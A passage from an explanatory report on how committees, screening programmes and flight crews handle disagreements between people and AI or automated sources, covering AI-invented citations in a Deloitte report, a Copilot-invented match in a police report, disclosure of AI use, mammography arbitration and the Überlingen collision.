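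The department published a corrected version in October, and Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The new version disclosed the use of an OpenAI language model, which the original had not mentioned. Deloitte did not say publicly that the model had produced the false references, though such models are known to invent citations. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. Even if that is true, readers who learn that some of the supporting evidence never existed have good reason to ask what the recommendations were based on.

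### The football match that never took place

The British case concerns a match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The city's Safety Advisory Group, in which the council, the police and others advise on event safety, decided on 16 October that no visiting fans should attend. West Midlands Police had recommended this, largely because of disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam a year earlier.

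After public criticism, the group met again on 24 October to reconsider the question, and its chair asked the police for a written report. The report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the United Kingdom had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary, reports that someone from the force traced the statement to a search with Microsoft Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination".

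The invented match can't explain the original ban, because it appeared in a report written a week after the ban. But according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, the police had sent the group a letter earlier, on 10 October, with questionable claims about Amsterdam, some of which came from an AI search.

It is not yet settled who was responsible. In August, the police conduct watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The watchdog has not decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

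Several people could have caught the error by looking at a list of fixtures. Cooke found that some of the report had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and that the officer in charge of intelligence had not helped prepare it. Senior officers approved the report. The advisory group was the last check, and the Home Affairs Committee concluded that the group had not challenged the police enough. The group had accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards, which gave the police a chance to add detail supporting a position they already held.

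Outsiders exposed the mistake once the report was public. Nick Timothy, a Conservative member of Parliament and Aston Villa fan, released it in November, according to Jewish News' *MP publishes full West Midlands police Maccabi Tel Aviv report*. The JC reported that Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told the Home Affairs Committee on 1 December that the match had never happened.

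It took another six weeks to find out that AI was involved. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the committee in December that the error came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he again denied that the force used AI and blamed a Google search. He corrected this in a letter on 12 January, and two days later Cooke's letter described the Copilot search. The committee accepted that Guildford had not knowingly misled it. Others in the force had disclosed the AI use internally by 6 January, but nobody had told Guildford.

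Cyprus Mail's *UK declares no confidence in police chief behind ban on Israeli fans* (2026) reports that Guildford told the committee in January he did not doubt his officers' integrity. Their integrity was not evidence that the match was real, because an honest officer can also pass on an invented one.

AI was only part of the trouble. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report, including these four:

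| What the police report stated | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham in 2023 | No such match took place. The claim came from a Copilot search. |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said they had deployed 1,200, and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. |
| Maccabi fans threw innocent members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter was thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group. |
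| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss. |

Cooke traces only the first of these to AI. The Home Affairs Committee adds that AI generated some of the false claims about the fans' behaviour, but Guildford later admitted that the figure of 5,000 was a "professional assumption". Both inquiries concluded that confirmation bias had led the police to give too much weight to information that fitted what they already believed.

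In both public cases, the false claims were specific, and someone with the right knowledge could disprove them quickly. A mistaken forecast or a subtly unbalanced summary would have been much harder to expose, so these cases don't show how often AI errors go unnoticed.

### Should groups require disclosure?

The best argument for a disclosure rule is that a group can't take account of a source it doesn't know about, such as the one behind the planner's "yes". The radiologists' results suggest that people who understand a source's weaknesses can also correct more errors when they know which source they are dealing with.

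The main difficulty is getting people to comply. Copilot use at West Midlands Police was unauthorized, so disclosing it would have meant admitting to breaking the rules. The force then suspended the tool, and the suspension was still in place in March, according to Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026). A suspension may reduce AI use, but it gives anyone who continues an even stronger reason to hide it.

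Even without a ban, members can keep more of their colleagues' trust by hiding their AI use than by disclosing it. Suppose that disclosure reduces trust in a member and that exposure by someone else reduces it twice as much. Hiding the AI use then loses less trust on average if the chance of exposure is below one in two. In an ordinary committee the chance is probably far lower, since few purchasing decisions receive parliamentary scrutiny. Schilke and Reimann argue that a mandatory disclosure rule therefore needs robust enforcement, or the people who obey it will lose trust while the others keep theirs.

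Disclosure is hard to enforce in a meeting. Schilke and Reimann mention AI detectors as one way to enforce it in a University of Arizona article on their research, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025). But detectors examine text, and the planner only said, "I think they'll make it." A planner who sincerely believes the analysis is their own would also see nothing to disclose.

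The article's other suggestion is to make AI use normal and accepted, which Schilke and Reimann think could reduce the loss of trust. That is plausible, but the failure of Almog's reassurance suggests that brief reassurance from the chair won't be enough. A more practical step would be to keep disclosures out of performance reviews, since Almog's workers had the specialist's score at stake. A plain "AI-assisted" label will also become less informative as AI use spreads. If four out of five members attach it to everything they bring, the committee will learn little from seeing it on the planner's forecast.

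### Labelling the claim instead of its author

A group can instead ask where each important claim came from and how anyone checked it. The planner, who would write "I used AI" under the first kind of rule, would then write that the on-time forecast came from a named assistant working from a delivery summary that ends in October, and that nobody has compared it with newer records. From this, the committee can see that the buyer's answer is a duplicate and that someone should call the supplier.

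Under this rule, everyone has to answer the same questions, including people who never use AI. The engineer would write that they saw the idle machines in person during last month's visit. A member who names an AI assistant as a source in answer to these questions may lose less trust than one who admits it unprompted, although none of the experiments described here tested this.

Labelling each claim with its source would also catch mistakes that have nothing to do with AI. An "AI-assisted" label on the police report would have warned the advisory group about the document as a whole, without showing which statements to doubt. If the police had needed to give a source for each statement, they would have had to find a record of the West Ham match and write "assumption" beside the figure of 5,000 officers.

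The closest experimental comparison comes from journalism. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod and Cools (2026) showed 40 people news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed disclosure. About two thirds preferred the detailed version, and most of those who preferred one line wanted the option to see the details. Not every form of disclosure reduced trust. The sample was small, and the labels described AI's part in writing an article, not the source of each claim. Readers' preferences also don't show which label leads to better judgments.

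Detailed labels take time to write and read. A committee can limit the work by labelling only the claims that would change its decision if they were false. For the pumps, that means the delivery forecast and perhaps the supplier's current output, but not the company's history.

Naming a source is not enough. The Deloitte report's footnotes named sources for individual claims, and some of those sources did not exist. The record of the check is therefore the more valuable part of the label. The word "checked" is too little, because people can misremember, as some of Mosier's pilots did. The record should name the person who opened the source and state what they found there, such as "Last delivery listed: 28 October".

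## Breast screening: what happens when AI and radiologists disagree

The radiologists who reviewed labelled and unlabelled AI marks each made the final decision alone. In many European screening programmes, two people read each mammogram separately. Disagreements go to arbitration, by discussion or by a third reader, to decide whether to recall the woman (invite her back for more tests). When an AI system replaces one of the two readers or joins them as a third, the arbitrators have to settle disagreements between AI and people.

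Later diagnoses show how well these disagreements were settled. Recalled women have further imaging and, if suspicion remains, a biopsy. Some women who are not recalled are diagnosed with cancer later, either between screenings (an interval cancer) or at the next one, usually two or three years on. Researchers have to wait that long to count missed cancers as well as needless recalls.

### A Stockholm trial with two radiologists and an AI

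*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which ran at a Stockholm hospital from April 2021 to June 2022. Two radiologists and an AI system read the mammograms of 55,581 women, each without seeing the others' results. If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it with the AI's scores and markings in front of them.

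Flags from one radiologist and the AI led to the discovery of 261 cancers, compared with 250 from the two radiologists' flags and 246 from the AI's alone. Houssami and Marinovich (2023) point out in *AI for mammography screening* that the comparison is limited because the AI's findings informed every discussion. The 250 cancers therefore don't show what two radiologists would have found in a programme without AI. The hospital has since replaced one of its two human readers with the AI, according to an announcement in Imaging Technology News (2024) by Lunit, which makes the AI and helped fund the trial.

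In 2025, Dembrower's team published a further analysis of how the discussions treated flags from different sources, covering 54,991 of the women. The figures below come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* and Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, with some counts calculated from the percentages.

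| Who flagged the case | Cases discussed | Recalled | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| One radiologist and the AI | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| All three | about 480 | 82.6% | 34.2% |

The AI alone raised almost the same number of flags as one radiologist alone. After discussion, radiologists recalled a third as many women from the AI's flags as from the single radiologist's flags, but found twice as many cancers among them. When Dembrower's team excluded very early, non-invasive cancers, the yield was still higher for the AI's flags, at 13% compared with 3% for flags from one radiologist.

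When two radiologists and the AI split two to one in favor of flagging a case, discussion was more likely to lead to a recall if both flags came from radiologists than if one came from the AI. When both radiologists flagged a case and the AI did not, 57% of the women were recalled after discussion, and 1.4 cancers were found per 100 cases discussed. When the AI and one radiologist flagged it, only 39% were recalled, but 9.7 cancers were found per 100 cases discussed.

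A person and an AI may miss different cancers, which is one reason to value agreement between them. Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, examined 26 cancers on which human readers and an AI from the same company had disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those people missed. The sample is small, but the result fits the Stockholm pattern.

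### Why a high cancer yield does not prove under-reliance

The Stockholm figures suggest that the radiologists relied too little on the AI, as the dermatology physicians did in the laboratory. But a high cancer rate among recalled women can also mean that the panel chose well. If the 86 women recalled after an AI flag included everyone in the flagged group who had cancer, recalling more of that group would only have led to needless tests.

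A Hungarian programme shows how much the yield can depend on the share of AI flags that lead to recall. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes how the programme used AI as an extra reader. When double reading led to no recall but the AI flagged the case, another radiologist reviewed it.

| Phase | AI flags reviewed | Recalled | Recalled women who had cancer |
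|---|---|---|---|
| First pilot | 396 | 6 (1.5%) | 6 (100%) |
| Larger pilot | 1,024 | 22 (2.1%) | 13 (59%) |
| Routine use | 1,186 | 48 (4.0%) | 11 (23%) |

The 100% yield in the first pilot doesn't mean the reviewer should have recalled many more women. During the pilots, the programme had already told the women their results were clear, which may have made reviewers reluctant to recall anyone without strong evidence. The phases also differed in their sites, and the programme set the AI to flag fewer cases before routine use. Several of the researchers work for the AI's maker.

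In Stockholm, the discussion did not recall 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged. It matters how many of them had cancer, but the trial did not check them straight away. Dembrower's team suggests that these women's mammograms may have contained signs that were less obvious to radiologists, so the low recall rate may not be due to distrust of AI. The team plans to count interval cancers once enough time has passed.

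When both radiologists in the trial had flagged a case and the AI had not, the discussions led to 40 recalls for each cancer found. By accepting that ratio, the radiologists implied that an AI flag also deserves a recall whenever the chance of cancer is at least 1 in 40. The follow-up will show how often cancer appeared in women whose AI flags the radiologists dismissed, though some of those cancers may have developed after the screening.

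### Two London centres with three years of follow-up

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres. They already knew which women had received a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. After exclusions, mostly of cases the AI could not process, 45,602 women remained.

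The researchers compared the decisions of the original two readers with those of the first reader and a Google AI system. Pairs drawn from 22 experienced readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases under each centre's usual rule. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, while the other arbitrated every proposed recall. The pairs viewed the images before the earlier opinions, and they knew which opinions came from the AI. Their decisions did not affect any patient's care. Several of the researchers work for Google.

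The table shows what would happen if a flag from either reader were enough for a recall, and what happened after arbitration.

| | Two people, either flags | Two people, after arbitration | Person and AI, either flags | Person and AI, after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Women with cancer who were recalled (sensitivity)** | | | | |
| Cancer found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
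| Interval cancer | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancer found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| **Healthy women who were not recalled (specificity)** | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The overall sensitivity looks low because it includes cancers found up to three years after screening, some of which may not have been visible at the time. The first row favours the two people because their own flags led to the discovery of the cancers in that row.

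Before arbitration, the pairing with AI flagged more than twice as many of the later cancers as the two human readers did. After arbitration, most of that advantage was gone, and the difference was about three percentage points. The pairing was still no worse than two human readers by the study's standard, which allowed a shortfall of up to five percentage points.

The arbitrators, working in pairs, correctly overruled the AI for 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it flagged (74%). They also overruled it for 93 women who did have cancer. Of these cancers, 13 had been found at the original screening, 28 appeared between screenings and 52 were found at the next one.

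Warren and colleagues reasonably weigh the 93 mistakes against the 2,307 correct decisions, but the rates are more informative. Judging from its reported sensitivity, the AI flagged about 105 women whose cancers appeared between screenings or at the next one. The arbitrators overruled 80 of those flags, or about 76%, almost the same share as for healthy women. For these later cancers, the arbitrators apparently couldn't tell the AI's correct flags from its false alarms.

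Even a better panel might not have caught the cancer in all 93 cases. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of them, and in 36 of these the AI had marked the wrong place. The woman did have cancer, but an arbitrator who saw normal tissue in the marked area had good grounds to reject the AI's finding. In another 24 cases, the AI had marked only the cancer. In the remaining 24, it had marked a cancer but had also marked other areas or missed a second cancer.

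Earlier mammograms may have misled the arbitrators. They had earlier images for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about half of all the cases they arbitrated with the AI. The AI did not use these images, so the arbitrators may have trusted their own comparison and dismissed a mark where they saw no change. The comparison may have made some cancers look harmless, even though extra evidence is usually a good reason to overrule a source that lacks it.

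Replacing the second reader saved time but moved some of the work to arbitration. Initial human readings fell by half, or by 46% after allowing for women whose images the AI could not process. Arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283, and by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. Warren and colleagues estimate a 40% saving in reading time, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, but their published counts give a saving of about a third on the same assumption.

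### How well arbitrators must judge

Marinovich, Lotter and Waddell (2024) calculated how good arbitrators would have to be for an AI reader to increase the number of cancers found. Their *Simulated arbitration of discordance between radiologists and artificial intelligence interpretation* used 108,970 screenings from Western Australia. In 20,120 of these, the AI and a radiologist disagreed and no arbitration had taken place. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations, assigning recall decisions at random and varying the chances of recall for women with and without cancer.

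Perfect arbitrators would have raised detection from 6.97 to 7.30 cancers per 1,000 screenings, about 36 more cancers in the whole group. Arbitrators who recalled every woman whose cancer the original screening had found would also have to recall at least 63% of the women with interval cancers to be at least 95% sure of any improvement. If they recalled only 80% of the women whose cancers the original screening had found, they would have to recall 91% of those with interval cancers. If they recalled more than 6.5% of the healthy women in these disputed cases, the overall recall rate would exceed the programme's existing rate.

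The London arbitrators fell far short of 63%. They recalled about 12 of the roughly 44 women with interval cancers whom at least one reader in the AI pairing had flagged. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different AI systems and populations, but it suggests that adding a reader who notices more cancers does little good if the arbitrators can't recognize when that reader is right.

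This difficulty existed before AI. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women in the Norwegian programme, where two radiologists read each mammogram and discuss any case that either finds suspicious. Of the cancers found at screening, 23% had been flagged by only one radiologist. Screening would have missed those 697 cancers if both radiologists had been required to agree.

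After discussion, 30,242 cases were dismissed. Compared with women whom neither radiologist had flagged, the dismissed women had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer and 2.8 times the odds of a cancer at the next screening. The absolute risk was still small. About 3.9 in 1,000 dismissed women had an interval cancer, compared with 1.7 in 1,000 of those neither radiologist had flagged.

The women's general susceptibility to cancer may explain some of the higher risk. Women whom the programme recalled and then cleared after further tests also had higher odds of an interval cancer (1.8 times). But the risk was higher still among the dismissed women, and Martiniussen and colleagues see a case for more individual follow-up. Similarly, a purchasing committee could sign the contract over the engineer's objection but call the supplier again in two weeks.

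### Which arbitration rule works best?

The simplest rule is to recall a woman if either reader flags her. In London, this rule would have recalled about 117 more women with cancer than arbitration did when AI was one of the readers, but also about 3,900 more healthy women, or 33 for each additional woman with cancer. The extra tests might still have missed some cancers, especially where the AI had marked the wrong place.

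*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies covering about a million screenings. In a German simulation of the either-reader rule, which recalls a patient if either reader flags the scan, recalls rose from 13.4% to as much as 25.5% without finding any more cancers. This rule suits cases where missing a problem would do serious harm and checking an alarm is easy. A committee could use it to decide when to phone a supplier, but probably not when to cancel a contract.

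Arbitration prevents many needless recalls but can become a bottleneck. In simulations covered by the review, replacing one reader with an AI sometimes more than tripled the number of arbitrations. Programmes can limit this by making the AI flag fewer cases. During routine use in Hungary, a stricter setting would have cut AI flags from 1,186 to 457 while still catching 10 of the 11 extra cancers. If reviewers must check more than 100 flags to find one cancer, a stricter setting may also help by giving them more time for each case.

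There is less evidence on whether discussion works better than a third reader. In a large trial of reading order, 33 of the 46 English centres used group discussion and 13 used a third reader, but *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) did not compare the two. When only the AI had flagged a case, discussion groups in Stockholm recalled 4.6% of the women, and single reviewers in routine screening in Hungary recalled 4.0%. Cancer was found in 22% and 23% of those recalled, respectively. The programmes used different AI systems, so these similar results can't show that the methods are equally good, but they give no sign that a second arbitrator made people readier to accept an AI's flag.

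Cooper and colleagues used records from 1.12 million women to examine whether the second reader should see the first reader's decision. When the first reader wanted a recall, the second disagreed in 38.6% of cases if the decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. Second readers were therefore more likely to agree with a recall decision they could see, and in programmes that arbitrate only disagreements, those cases would skip arbitration. Seeing that the first reader had not wanted a recall made almost no difference.

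After arbitration, centres recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader worked blind and 4.16% otherwise, with no clear difference in the number of cancers found. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader worked blind, even though they made their decisions first, so some of the gap in recalls probably came from differences between centres. The influence on second readers is still a good reason to keep initial judgments separate.

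In a Dutch group of 99,013 women, blinded second readers added 612 recalls, which led to the discovery of 82 additional cancers (*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*).

Even when the first readings are blinded, it is unclear whether arbitrators should know which flags came from the AI. The Stockholm and London arbitrators knew, so neither study can show whether they would have accepted more of the AI's correct flags without labels. In an experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, knowing the source helped second readers correct errors, but there was no arbitration stage. In a useful test, some panels would see the marks without their source and record a decision before learning which reader had made them.

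### What screening cannot show about committees

The arbitrators in these studies dealt with one AI system at a time, so the results can't show how radiologists would handle two systems that agree or conflict.

The arbitrators could examine the area the AI had marked, with all of the AI's evidence on their screen. A committee, however, may have to judge an open-ended answer based on documents only one member has seen.

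Cancer is also rare among the women screened. In London, 584 of the 8,732 arbitrations involved a woman who had cancer or was diagnosed with it within 39 months. Rejecting most AI flags is sensible when cancer is this rare, but a committee could do great damage by rejecting three quarters of its AI warnings if the odds of a real problem were nearly even.

Finally, screening arbitrators know that an AI has read the mammogram and what it flagged, whereas a committee whose members hide their use of AI may not know that one of the answers it is weighing came from an AI.

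## Flight crews and navigation teams: training, rules and field observation

Pilots and ships' navigators have had decades to work out how to settle disagreements between people and instruments. They often have to do so while moving, whereas screening programmes can hold a disputed mammogram until a panel has time to examine it. Airlines train pilots in crew resource management (CRM), which teaches them to use all available information, equipment and people, including a junior colleague who thinks the captain is wrong.

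### What crew resource management has crews do

*Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, traces CRM to the late 1960s and 1970s. Better engines and instruments had made mechanical failures rarer, so most accidents involved mistakes by crews. In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet concentrated on a faulty landing-gear light and did not notice that the aircraft was descending into the Florida Everglades. In 1978, a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The other crew members had mentioned the fuel but had not persuaded him to act.

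The early courses borrowed from business-school training and assessed pilots' personalities and leadership styles. Pilots didn't much like them, and a change of attitude in the classroom was hard to measure or transfer to the cockpit. Over about two decades, trainers turned to specific behaviours that an instructor can watch for during a simulated flight.

One of these is dividing the work so that somebody is always monitoring. One pilot flies while the other watches the instruments and calls out deviations. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins's anthropological study of airline cockpits, describes the calls on final approach. The monitoring pilot speaks up whenever the speed is more than five knots from the target, and at 500 feet gives the height, speed and rate of descent whether or not anything is wrong.

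Crews also learn a routine called "verbalize, verify, monitor". Before acting, a pilot announces the action, a colleague confirms that it fits the plan, and both watch the result. On the purchasing committee, the chair might say, "I'm about to sign because we believe the pumps will ship by 1 March." The engineer then has a chance to object, and the committee knows which belief to keep checking after the chair signs.

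Crew members are supposed to volunteer relevant information even if nobody asks, and to keep trying until the other person has understood. Some courses teach four steps: probe, alert, challenge and emergency. The engineer might first ask whether anyone has visited the supplier since October. If that has no effect, the engineer reports the idle machines, then says plainly that the committee shouldn't sign before someone telephones the plant, and finally asks the chair to stop the vote. The steps help a junior person because each is an expected part of the job and therefore less of a personal affront.

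Finally, current training assumes that every crew will make mistakes. Earlier generations of pilots were expected to be nearly perfect, so they had reason to play down their errors. If errors are considered normal, they are easier to admit, and the crew can correct them sooner. The same attitude might make the planner more willing to say that the "yes" came from an AI assistant.

### How well the training works

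Researchers usually evaluate CRM training at four levels: whether trainees like it, what they learn, whether they behave differently, and whether the organization benefits, for example through fewer accidents. Salas and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2001 and again in *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), which covered 28 further evaluations in aviation, medicine, offshore oil and other fields. Trainees generally liked the courses, but the results for learning and behaviour were mixed. As in 2001, the reviewers couldn't tell whether the training had made organizations safer.

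More encouraging results come from *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008), a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 16 separate evaluations. Trainees rated the training 4 out of 5 on average, and it had large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. The behavioural result matters most for a committee, since people can approve of speaking up and still stay quiet. But 16 studies is few, and O'Connor and colleagues asked researchers to report their data more fully so that others could calculate effect sizes. Crews may also behave better when they know an instructor is scoring them.

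Accidents are so rare that it is hard to show whether training reduces them. Suppose untrained crews have one fatal accident in every two million flights and training halves that rate. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement would need about 90 million flights by trained crews and as many by untrained ones. An airline making half a million flights a year would take 360 years to complete it. Comparing accident rates before and after airlines introduced CRM can't isolate the effect of the training, because aircraft, warning systems and air traffic control were improving too.

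A purchasing department could test its own procedures much more easily. If a new procedure cut wrong decisions from 20% to 10%, the department would need about 200 orders under each procedure to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet approached each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany and collided near the town of Überlingen. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, 69 people died on the Tupolev and two on the Boeing.

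Both aircraft carried a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft by radio and tells the pilots to climb or descend if there is a risk of collision. A centre in Zurich was controlling both aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators (BFU), found that the centre's management had for years tolerated a single controller working at quiet times of night while the other rested. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) adds that the centre's main telephone line was out of order, and that the controller was trying to reach another airport on the reserve line until two minutes before the accident. The controller should have told the Tupolev to move at least 90 seconds before the collision, but did so only 44 seconds before.

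| Seconds before the collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of nearby traffic | TCAS warns of nearby traffic |
| 44 | | The controller orders a descent |
| 36 | TCAS orders a descent, and the crew obeys | TCAS orders a climb, and the crew keeps descending |
| 22 | TCAS orders a faster descent | |
| 13 | The crew tells Zurich about its TCAS descent | |
| 0 | Both aircraft are at 34,890 feet | Both aircraft are at 34,890 feet |

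The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. The cockpit transcript, in an appendix to the BFU's report, includes the remark "It says 'climb'" and the reply "He [the controller] is guiding us down". Someone then asked, "Descend?" A crew member had raised the right question, as CRM recommends, but the crew had only half a minute to answer it. The Boeing's copilot had left for the lavatory 12 seconds before the first warning, so its captain began the descent without a second pilot at the controls.

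The controller's order was late, but the Tupolev might still have survived by following it if the Boeing had stayed level at 36,000 feet. By the moment of impact the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet, enough to pass safely below an aircraft at that altitude. The two aircraft would also have moved apart if both crews had obeyed TCAS. They collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller.

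The crews had no consistent rule to follow. The BFU found that the international regulations, national rules and manufacturers' instructions for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, thinks it unfair to blame the Tupolev's crew, because American regulations clearly gave TCAS priority over the controller while the international ones did not address the question. Albright also describes an earlier warning, a near miss in Japan in January 2001, 17 months before the collision. A trainee controller gave one of two airliners an instruction that conflicted with its TCAS advice, and the aircraft, with 677 people on board between them, missed each other by 35 feet.

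### When one source should always have priority

After Überlingen, the BFU found that the design of TCAS "provides only one procedure" (quoted in FlightGlobal), which is to follow the system's order even if that means departing from the controller's instructions. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common rules for airlines, changed its procedures accordingly in 2003. Pilots now obey TCAS over the controller and report that they are doing so, and the controller stops directing the aircraft until the conflict is over.

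The rule works because of several features that an AI assistant in a committee usually lacks, so its success does not mean that machines should generally overrule people.

TCAS covers only whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, and the rule giving it priority applies only to that decision. Warnings that the aircraft is about to stall or hit the ground take precedence over it. The purchasing committee's assistants will answer questions about pumps, contract law or the weather in the same confident tone, so a rule giving an assistant priority would have to specify which questions it covers.

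Engineers can also test TCAS on large numbers of simulated encounters before pilots have to trust it, and they can judge each result by whether the two aircraft stay apart. Even so, they later revised the software to better handle cases in which one crew flies against its advice. An assistant that forecasts deliveries may have no test record, and its developer may replace the underlying model next month.

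Two TCAS units also exchange signals, so if one issues a command to climb, the other issues a command to descend. The controller's instruction was not part of that exchange. Two AI assistants on a committee have no such link, and a rule of always following your own assistant would leave the buyer and the finance officer acting on conflicting advice. Coordination matters most where people act separately on different advice. If the planner schedules production around the first supplier while the buyer cancels that supplier's contract, the company may do worse than if both had followed the same mistaken forecast.

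Finally, the pilots had no time to deliberate. The BFU argued that stopping to consult the controller might leave a crew too little time to manoeuvre. A committee can normally wait an hour for a phone call, so a fixed rule would save little time and would ignore whatever the engineer knows. An automatic block on payments to a bank account that doesn't match the supplier's records is a better candidate for priority. The check is narrow, the company can test it on old payments, and the money might be lost during a delay.

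### What crews do when instruments disagree

When airspeed readings conflict, pilots stabilize the aircraft before deciding which reading to believe. An airliner typically has an airspeed display for each pilot and a standby display, with separate sensors. If the displays disagree, the crew switches off automatic controls that may be relying on a false reading, then sets the nose angle and engine power to values that should keep the aircraft at a safe speed. Once the flight is stable, the pilots compare the displays with one another and with other evidence, such as speed over the ground from satellite navigation.

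This sequence would suit the purchasing committee, which could first take a step that is reasonable whichever assistant is right, such as reserving a small backup order, and then find out which forecast was wrong. This costs money and works only if a safe holding action exists. A small reservation is not enough if the factory will close unless the full order of pumps arrives next week.

Comparing instruments also works only if they don't fail together. In November 2014, two of the three sensors that measured the angle of the airflow on a Lufthansa Airbus froze at similar readings during a climb from Bilbao. The flight computers rejected the third sensor, which was working, because its readings differed from those of the other two. They pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent. The purchasing committee would make the same mistake if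 it rejected the finance officer's "no" because the buyer and the planner had matching answers that both came from one file.

For this reason, nose angle and engine power give pilots a better check than a vote does. These readings don't come from the airspeed sensors, so ice on those sensors can't distort them. The engineer's visit to the plant has a similar advantage over having an AI read the delivery record again.

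### How a ship's crew or a cockpit reasons as a whole

Much of this cross-checking takes place between people and objects, and no one person does all of it. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh therefore treat a whole ship's bridge or cockpit as the unit of study. In their theory of distributed cognition, a process counts as thinking because of how its parts work together, and those parts may include several people, a chart and a dial.

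In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) applied this approach to navigation on US Navy ships. *Naval Collective Intelligence*, Shalizi's critical review of the book, describes how the crew of a helicopter carrier found the ship's position near shore before satellite navigation. Sailors measured the direction, or bearing, of three landmarks, and a colleague drew a line from each landmark on the chart. The ship should be where the lines meet. The crew also predicted the ship's next position from its course and speed, and repeated the procedure every few minutes.

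Two lines on a chart nearly always cross, so two bearings give a position but no warning if one is wrong. A third line that misses the crossing forms a triangle with the other two, and a large triangle is a sign that the navigator should measure again. The ship is often outside this triangle, although Shalizi writes that it lies inside. If each bearing is equally likely to be off to the left or the right, and the errors are independent, the ship is inside only one time in four.

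A committee can make a similar mistake with three estimates of a delivery date. Even if the estimates are independent and each is equally likely to be early or late, the true date falls outside their range a quarter of the time. Shared errors make that more likely.

A shared error can make the bearings agree. If the compass is off by a few degrees, all three lines turn by the same angle. They usually still form a triangle, but if the ship and the three landmarks lie on one circle, the lines meet at a single wrong point. Navigators can reduce this risk by choosing landmarks in a different arrangement, but not by having a fourth person repeat the same three measurements.

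In the cockpit study, Hutchins draws on more than 100 flights as an observer and an airline's manual to describe how the crew of an MD-80 airliner keeps track of the speeds it needs for landing. Heavier aircraft must land faster, so one pilot looks up the aircraft's weight and finds the card printed for it. For 122,000 pounds, the card gives a landing speed of 128 knots with the wing flaps fully extended. The pilot posts the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud. The other pilot repeats them, and each moves small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the edge of a dial. Before landing, both pilots compare their bugs with the card and with each other's.

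After that, neither pilot has to remember the numbers, because a glance shows whether the needle is near a bug. Hutchins sees the bugs as part of a memory that belongs to the cockpit, not as an improvement to the pilots' own memory. The pilots create this memory during a quiet period, about half an hour before landing, and use it when they are busy.

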